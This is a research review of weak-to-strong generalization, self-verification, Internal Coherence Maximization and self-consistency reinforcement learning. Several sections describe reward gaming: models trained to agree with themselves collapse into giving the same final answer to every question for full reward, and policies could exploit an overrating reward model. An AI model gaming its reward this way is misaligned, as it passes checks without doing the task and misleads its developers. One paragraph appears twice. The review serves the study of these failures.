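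Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of several ChatGPT responses a human rater would prefer. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to pre-train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Letting the student overrule its supervisor |
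| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Raters' preferences | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the responses |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the results were weakest for predicting which responses raters prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. A model that predicts these preferences can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Extra training on the responses raised PGR on this task by 0.1 to 0.2. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 only when Burns and colleagues also stopped training at the best point, which they found by checking against the true labels.

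On the language questions, the most effective method was a "confidence loss". In plain fine-tuning, the student's target for each question is the supervisor's probability $w$ that the proposed answer is right. The confidence loss changes the target to

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,s$$

where $s$ is the student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that verdict. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.8 but the student thinks it is wrong. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.2$, so training now pushes the student towards "wrong". The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the labels what the task is.

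This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. (AI agents that researched training methods later reached 0.97.) Small students did slightly worse with the method than without it, probably because their own verdicts were less reliable. The method also sets the student's cut-off so that half of its verdicts are "right" and half "wrong". This is suitable only when the developers know roughly how common each label is.

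### Why a student can outperform its labels

A student that reproduced its supervisor's labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues think students do better partly because they already represent the concept behind the labels. To test this, they used true labels to train a simple classifier on the student's internal activity. The classifier got 72% of answers right on average before the student was fine-tuned and 78% after it was fine-tuned on weak labels, so the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal activity.

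The other reason is that some mistakes are hard to copy. Like the model of a single chess player, a student can avoid its supervisor's random mistakes but may learn the consistent ones.

Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of mistakes, and the results varied widely. When the mistakes were all on the longest questions, students began to copy them much sooner. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's label to the end of every question, so that the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to about 0.05 with it.

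When the gap between the two models was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned their supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires true labels. Larger students copied the mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

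### A proof for a simple kind of data

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, a student can correct its teacher's labels. Each input contains random noise and two signals that indicate the right label. An easy signal always looks the same for a given label, while a hard signal comes in two opposite forms, like a shape that can be light on a dark background or dark on a light one.

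The teacher is a linear model, so its responses to the two opposite forms cancel, and it has to guess when an input contains only hard signals. The student has a layer of nonlinear units, some of which can learn to respond to one form and some to the other.

The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, so the hard signal is paired with a correct label in the student's training data. The student can then recognise hard signals in inputs where the teacher was guessing. Similarly, a doctor who can spot only large tumours will label scans of them correctly, and a student who studies those scans may notice a faint sign that often appears beside large tumours and also beside small ones.

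In one experiment, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The teacher got 85% right, as we would expect if it was right on every input with an easy signal and guessed on the rest. About three-quarters of the inputs with a hard signal therefore had correct labels. With 20,000 examples, the student became almost perfect early in training, then lost accuracy as it fitted the teacher's wrong labels. With 2,000 examples it beat the teacher even at the end of training, and with 75 it did about as well as the teacher.

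The proof shows that, with plenty of data, the student at some point in training predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. It assumes, among other things, that easy signals are stronger or more common than hard ones and that enough inputs contain both. Oh and colleagues observed the later decline but did not prove it. They also experimented with pictures of handwritten digits, dimming some to make them hard. The student's best average gain was about 2.4 percentage points, and with the fewest examples it did slightly worse than its teacher.

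Other proofs assume the student has different advantages. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: greater capacity than the teacher, stronger or different constraints on what it can fit, and training that stops early. So there may be no single explanation that covers every case.

### When weak supervision makes the student worse

In all of these experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. Real supervisors also have to judge unfamiliar material, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by training a weak model on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor.

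Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, so that it learns something about the task before it starts to weight some supervisors more than others. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, although the student's training used no true labels. The method can do little about a mistake that all the supervisors share, because their agreement would make the student treat that example as an easy one.

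The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from, either. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits. Suppose supervisor A has an average squared error of 3, all of it in patterns the student can learn, and supervisor B has an error of 5, of which the student can learn only 1. B's student inherits less error, even though A is more accurate.

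In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the supervisors' error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with true labels. The student's error is then $2 + 1 = 3$ if it inherits only the small part, but $2 + 4 = 6$ if it inherits only the large part, which is worse than its supervisors' error.

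Developers can't tell these situations apart by collecting more unlabelled examples alone. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors and students make the same predictions, but the truth differs. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one case and worse in the other. A limited number of true labels can settle the choice, and the number depends on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. These results cover squared error and linear learners, so they don't establish how many labels a developer would need to fine-tune a whole language model. But they are consistent with Burns and colleagues' finding that labels of equal accuracy had very different effects in language models.

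### Choosing which weak labels to trust

If some weak labels do harm, it makes sense not to use them all. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, they train the student on its own answer. Otherwise they use the supervisor's label, after adjusting it slightly towards the labels of similar questions. They tested this with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, as the student:

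| Training method | PGR on science questions | PGR on yes/no reading questions | PGR on everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Selective labels | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The confidence loss reinforces the student's answers even when it doesn't know the right one, and on the reading questions this made it perform worse than its supervisor. The selective method avoided this but recovered only 15% of the gap, and it needs true labels from another set of questions to train the classifier. If the student always used its own answers instead, it would need no outside labels, but nothing would correct its mistakes.

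*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate, from the weak supervisor's internal activity, whether each of its answers is right, and keeps only the answers rated most trustworthy. In chess, a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters solved only 6.9% of puzzles, but about 95% of the answers kept by the filter were right. A student with 14 billion parameters solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on the filtered answers, compared with 38.1% after training on a random selection of the supervisor's answers.

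It even beat a student trained on the same number of random puzzles with true labels, which solved 39.9%. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's answers with the true ones, the student solved 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but that alone did not explain the gain for the largest students. They raised the final score to 48.2% by training successively larger models, each on the filtered answers of the one before. The method worked less well with another model family, OLMo 2, where the largest student solved 41.5% of puzzles with filtered labels and 54.5% with true ones.

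Their results also show that PGR is hard to interpret without the untrained student's score, because a high PGR may mostly reflect what the student could already do. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the supervisor scored 52.6%, and the largest student would have scored 87.0% if trained on true labels. But the student scored 79.4% before any training, which corresponds to a PGR of $26.8/34.4 \approx 0.78$. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. On their measure, training on random weak labels recovered 87% of the possible gain, and training on filtered ones recovered about 101%.

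The filter and the classifier both make a limited supply of true labels go further, but both still need some from a related source. The filter worked when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions and used it on another, but it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Training only on easy problems avoids wrong labels altogether, but it works only if what the model learns applies to harder problems. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how well people solve them. Models trained on puzzles rated below about 1,000 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

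Two studies from 2024 were more optimistic, though *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes and then challenges them. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that training only on easy tasks could even be better than training on all tasks. Their reward models, which judge answers instead of producing them, did generalize, but models that simply learned from easy solutions did not do so reliably.

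Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ratings of difficulty were part of the problem, so they used the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six tests. They treated the models like students in an exam and estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta$ for each question, using the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The researchers sorted each test's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

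Models improved most on questions close in difficulty to those they had trained on. On a broad knowledge test, models trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on neighbouring groups, but their gains faded quickly from about the middle of the range. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made models worse, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. The pattern was similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. School mathematics was a partial exception, where Qwen models generalized moderately well but Llama models mostly didn't.

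The training sets were each a tenth of a test, about 130 problems for school mathematics and 117 for science, which may be too few to teach a model much at any level. A model might generalize further from thousands of easy examples.

How Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty also affects what their result means for human supervision. Human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty for models and answer length on one mathematics test, and many were near zero or negative. The "easy" questions in the 2024 studies may therefore have included many that were hard for models, which would help explain why training on them worked so well. But if the aim is to train on problems that people can label, difficulty for people is what matters. The 2024 results could hold for human supervision even if models rarely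 generalize from questions that are easy for them to questions that are hard for them.

Later evidence is mixed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train five models, each on one difficulty level of a mathematics dataset. The models trained on hard problems did well on easier ones, but those trained on easy problems struggled with harder ones. Their average scores across all five levels were nearly identical, so an overall score would not have shown this difference. On a separate test with equal numbers of problems from each level, the models trained on the two hardest levels did best, although the paper had also used that test to pick the best version of each model.

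*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports better results with Rubik's Cubes. Models trained on cubes up to three turns from solved could also solve cubes four or five turns away. The results may differ so much because extra turns only require more of the same procedure, while a hard mathematics problem may need an idea that never appears in the easy ones. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that practice on easier factory puzzles helped a model only when those puzzles were suitably related to the harder ones.

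The results may differ so much because a cube puzzle with two more turns just needs more of the same procedure, while a hard mathematics problem may need an idea that never appears in the easy ones. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that practice on easier factory puzzles helped a model only when those puzzles were suitably related to the harder ones.

### How well a small model stands in for a person

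Copying a person's mistakes may be much easier for a student model than copying a small model's. Language models are trained on huge amounts of human writing, which gives them a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong. They get no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. If a student could predict its human supervisor as Maia-2 predicts weak chess players, PGR might fall toward the near-zero level that Burns and colleagues found when they added the supervisor's verdict to each question.

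Burns and colleagues also tested image models that had learned from pictures without labels, to check whether their earlier students had succeeded only because their pre-training included human writing. AlexNet, an older network that scored 56.6% at naming the objects in pictures, supervised a stronger model that scored 74.9% when trained on true labels. Trained on AlexNet's labels instead, the stronger model scored 64.2%, a PGR of 0.42. So a student can beat its supervisor even when its pre-training didn't include the answers, at least on a task that people do easily.

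In other ways a small model may be a worse supervisor than a person. It labels each example once, while a person can look things up, ask the student to explain its answer, or get help from another model. Burns and colleagues suggest having people with limited knowledge, such as eight-year-olds, supervise strong models to see whether the results are similar.

With either kind of supervisor, developers still need true labels to measure PGR and to find the best moment to stop training. On tasks that no person can judge, they would not have those labels, so they would have to assume that a method that worked on checkable tasks still works.

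Burns and colleagues also left open whether a student trained on weak labels could safely supply rewards. They measured how often the student predicted raters' preferences on ordinary responses. In reinforcement learning, another model would be trained to produce responses that the student scores highly, and it could learn to produce ones that the student overrates.

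## Using a model's own judgement to label its training data

A model may be able to judge answers better than it produces them, as people often can. If so, developers could have it grade its own answers and train it on the ones it rates highly, without labels from people or weaker models.

### The generation-verification gap

Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right in one attempt. It then writes eight answers to each question and picks the one it thinks is best, and 55% of its picks are right. Random picks would be right 40% of the time, so its generation-verification gap is 15 points, which is roughly what it could gain by training on its picks. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a perfect judge would find a right answer to 98% of them, because $1 - 0.6^8 \approx 0.98$.

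Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged every answer once. The researchers kept the answers that the model rated highly and compared their accuracy with that of all its answers. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement:

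$$\text{relative gap} = \text{average over questions of } \frac{\text{accuracy of kept answers} - \text{accuracy of all answers}}{1 - \text{accuracy of all answers}}$$

In the example above, the relative gap would be $15/60 = 25\%$ if every question were equally hard. The table shows the results for Qwen-2 models that explained their judgement and then gave each answer a score from 1 to 10.

| Parameters | Accuracy of all answers | Gap in points | Relative gap |
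|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

With this way of judging, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used in pre-training. The gap in points did not, because better models make fewer mistakes and those mistakes are harder to notice. Other ways of judging were less reliable. When models gave only the probability that an answer was correct, the answers that one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rated highest were 5.6 points less accurate than its answers overall.

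The smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own work. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that small models often changed right answers to wrong ones when revising them. A model with 4 billion parameters got better at logic puzzles about two or three people through self-training, but could not progress to puzzles about six to eight people without true labels.

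The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below one point in every model Song and colleagues tested, probably because checking a fact requires knowing it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a large gap, although the researchers expected one because the puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. The accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing and may have found even checking the puzzles too hard.

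Training on selected answers also shrinks the gap. When Song and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The 7-billion-parameter model also solved fewer problems than before when given many attempts. This did not happen when the researchers used true labels to select its answers.

Developers can train a model's judgement directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge their own solutions. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge raised its accuracy at judging another model's solutions to 62%, while training it to solve problems left that accuracy at about 46%. Training to judge also made the models about as good at solving problems as ordinary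 training did. But with 7 billion parameters, training to solve improved judgement almost as much as training to judge. The method still needs outside labels, because the model's judgements are marked using reference answers.

### What sharpening can add

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as training that shifts a model towards the answers it already rates highly. Huang and colleagues ask how this could help when the model both writes and scores the answers, with no outside information. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that such reprocessing cannot create information the model lacked.

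Their explanation is that a model can hold information that is hard for it to use. In their simplest version, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole answer. The model can easily calculate this score for any given answer, but finding the highest-scoring answer may require a long search.

For example, suppose an answer has two words. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 as the first word and B a probability of 0.4. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that picks the most likely word at each step will start with A and miss its most probable answer. If it samples several complete answers and compares them, it will probably find that answer. Training on it then teaches the model to give it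 straight away.

Huang and colleagues tried this with seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. This was often more accurate than picking the most likely token at each step. In some of these cases they also fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, and the fine-tuned model kept much of the accuracy gain without writing 50 answers each time.

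Developers can also sharpen a model with reinforcement learning, using its own score as the reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. The ideal result gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a probability

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

where $\pi$ is the original model. With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results, which is the same as a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole answers. As in the chess example, this makes a right answer more likely when the errors are scattered, but less likely when one wrong answer is more common. Sharpening helps only if the answers a model rates highly tend to be right, and selecting from samples also requires the model to produce such answers often enough to find them.

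### Recognising facts and recalling them

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia, but Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it. They fine-tuned eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Every model learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before it could supply the answer itself. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

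They found a similar pattern in leading models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will therefore accept the correct score and reject the incorrect one about 70% of the time ($0.80 \times 0.88$).

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Davidson and colleagues mostly had models judge answers from elsewhere, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own. A model that says the capital of France is London because it learned the wrong fact will probably also accept London when it checks. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model could improve by choosing among its own answers, so the gap they found may be of little use for self-training.

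Outdated facts are another problem. When the researchers retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed both the old and new answers. Such a model could approve contradictory training data.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

The methods so far judge answers one at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for a set of labels that make sense together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and has a base model label each one true or false. It gives a set of labels $D$ the score

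$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; I(D)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label on claim $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing the others. For four labels, the logarithms add up to −0.42 if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, and to −2.77 if it can only guess. A high score suggests that the labels follow one idea that the model understands.

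Labelling every claim "true" would also be predictable, so the method needs a consistency rule. Two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. When the task was to compare chatbot responses, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label without this rule.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The labels false, true, false, true are consistent and easy to predict from one another, but so are the opposite labels, which fit the idea of being harmful. Only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" favours the first set.

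Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
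4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, it accepts with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls.

The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps it escape from a poor set of labels. On one test, starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. After the search, the developers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

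*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that the supervision comes from what the model learned in pre-training. A pretrained model gives some combinations of answers a higher joint probability than others, and the search looks for a probable combination. The method should therefore work when what the model learned fits the task well. The main proof covers training that also uses some true labels, and the paper offers a conjecture for training without any.

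### Results and attempts to reproduce them

Wen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with models fine-tuned on the labels supplied with each dataset and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model. These are the accuracies on new examples:

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
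| Judging answers that involve common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Each supplied label for Alpaca came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. This comparison therefore shows that ICM beat ordinary human labels rather than perfect ones.

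The blog task tests for ability beyond that of human labellers. Five people the researchers hired got about 60% right, so their labels would have been a poor guide for a model that could reach 80%. But in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) got about 75% from the same base model without any examples, perhaps because they removed a stray space at the end of the prompt. They got about 78% with true labels as examples, so ICM could add only a few points.

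Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods did nearly as well on the first three tasks. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt achieved 53–93% of the improvement from true labels, presumably by showing the model what kind of task it faced. Another method fed the model's predictions back as examples, enforced consistency, and fine-tuned the model on the results. It achieved 91–99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on true labels. The high scores are therefore stronger evidence that a base model's ability to do these tasks is easy to bring out than that ICM's elaborate search is necessary.

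The TruthfulQA result also has a flaw. Shrivastava and colleagues report that its consistency rule used the true labels to decide which answers to the same question had to match. If four wrong answers must all receive the same label, a model that recognises one of them as false can label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. They also ran Wen and colleagues' code on Alpaca. Label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, and a developer without true labels would not have known when to stop.

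In their most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that reward model to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another chatbot with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. A reward model that Anthropic uses in production gave the two chatbots similar average scores. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

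The reward models differed more. With 5,000 examples, the one based on human labels was more accurate on average, and on two hard sets of questions it reached 66% while most of the others were close to chance. Wen and colleagues think this is because ICM can only draw on knowledge already in the model, while good human labels can add to it. Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar difference when they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to 30,000. With true labels, the extra data raised accuracy by about ten points, but their unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some collapsed.

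### When the most prominent concept is the wrong one

ICM's main limit is that it finds whichever concept is most prominent in the model, which may not be the one the developers want. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no basis for connecting the sun with quality, and ICM did no better than chance.

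A failure like this is easy to notice if the developers know the right answers. It would be more dangerous if the model found a different concept that looked plausible. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with several related methods. One feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples, and others train simple classifiers on its internal activity. The paper did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model.

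In one test, the model chose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, picked at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation made much less difference, probably because it is less prominent to the model than someone's opinion.

In another test, the prompt asked which political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method produced labels that matched the speakers' political leanings better than they matched the facts. Such labels could look reasonable because they would be consistent and easy to predict from one another. The same could happen with a popular misconception if a model represents what people believe more prominently than what is true.

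Real data can also be unbalanced. A developer who wants to detect malicious computer commands, for instance, will mostly have harmless examples. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no unsupervised method had more than a 75% chance of ranking a harmless sequence of commands above a malicious one. A classifier trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 87% with a large model but only 67% with a smaller one. The unsupervised methods were also about as confident when labelling political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, as when labelling mathematics.

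Canavan and colleagues tried combining several classifiers and adding labels from easy tasks to the unsupervised training. Both helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. Wen and colleagues recommend that people describe the concept they want and inspect a sample of the labels. But inspecting labels is hardest on the tasks where developers most need unsupervised methods, because nobody can tell a correct label from one that is merely consistent with the others.

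## When rewarding a model for agreeing with itself works and when it collapses

Developers can also use consistency as a reward in reinforcement learning. The labels are then no longer fixed, because each update changes the model that produces them. This training can go well for hundreds of updates before the model learns to agree with itself without solving the problems.

### How the loop works

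Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the usual method as a loop:

1. The model writes many answers to each question in a batch. In their experiments, it wrote 32 answers to each of 16 questions.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one for each question.
3. Each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
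4. Reinforcement learning updates the model, and the loop starts again with new questions.

A majority-vote reward treats the model's most common answer as correct. Suppose the model answers a question 32 times, and 14 of the answers are "12", 10 are "15" and the rest are scattered. Training then makes "12" more likely and every other answer less likely, even if the right answer is 15. The vote adds almost no computation, because reinforcement learning already requires many answers to each question.

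Confidence rewards use the model's own probabilities instead of a vote. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Another rewards low entropy, meaning the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. A third rewards "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely.

### Early gains

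*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result by Zuo and colleagues, who used majority-vote rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The accuracy of the model's majority answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, its single answers were right more often than the majority of 64 answers had been before, so it had done more than learn to give its old majority answers on the first try.

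Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy after training on each set. For two of the training sets, it did about as well as training with true answers. For the third, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the accuracy achieved by training with true answers.

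### Rising reward and falling accuracy

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then fell as the reward jumped. Training with true answers continued to help. After 1,200 updates, the model trained to agree with itself responded to every question with incoherent text and the final answer 1.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a model with 3 billion parameters that gave 0 as its final answer whatever the question. It earned full reward because all its attempts agreed. In the following examples, the model could still do the science, but its final answer no longer depended on its working. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and in another problem it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, but it answered 0 both times.

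Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every question. This strategy is also hard to unlearn, because a group of answers that all earn the same reward produces no update.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting and four confidence rewards on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. They tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, numbers of answers and penalties for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

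The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly. But Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried, including one where majority voting stayed stable. The difference may be partly because He and colleagues tuned each method separately.

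### Why some models last longer

How long a model lasts before collapsing depends heavily on its earlier training. He and colleagues measured this as the number of updates until fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those that true answers would have given. Under settings that sped up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 updates. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

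He and colleagues therefore suggest using such a short run to choose which model to train. This took less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train all seven models with true answers. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with those that true answers would give. A developer without true answers would need another warning sign, such as the sudden jump in reward that Shafayat and colleagues observed.

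In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialised in mathematics improved lastingly with majority-vote training. To prepare a general model, Llama-3.2-3B, for this kind of training, the researchers trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on about 43,500 problems with their full reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model substantially, but it didn't help when they had replaced the full reasoning with final solutions alone.

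Rahman and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether a model's reasoning supports its final answers. This is plausible, since a model whose answers already depend little on its reasoning may more easily switch to giving one answer for everything.

### Sharpening one question at a time

He and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by sharpening. Suppose the most common answer to a question has probability $p$, and training includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. If training continued until it found the best balance between the reward and the penalty, the new probability would be

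$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. An update in actual training covers only part of each step. As with other kinds of sharpening, this should help only on questions where the model's most likely answer is right.

To test this, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 questions, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

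But a model can also improve on questions where its most common answer was wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems, almost all with a wrong majority answer, still improved its scores on two mathematics competitions. Wilson and colleagues looked at 66 hard problems that a model had not trained on and whose majority answer was wrong at the start. After 20 updates with majority-vote rewards on other problems, the majority answer was right for 13 of the 66, about three times as many as would change from resampling the answers alone.

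Some of this improvement could come from the model learning simpler things, such as finishing an answer and marking it clearly. When Wilson and colleagues trained the same model with true rewards, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight updates. Whatever the model learns carries over from one question to another, which the formula for a single question can't explain.

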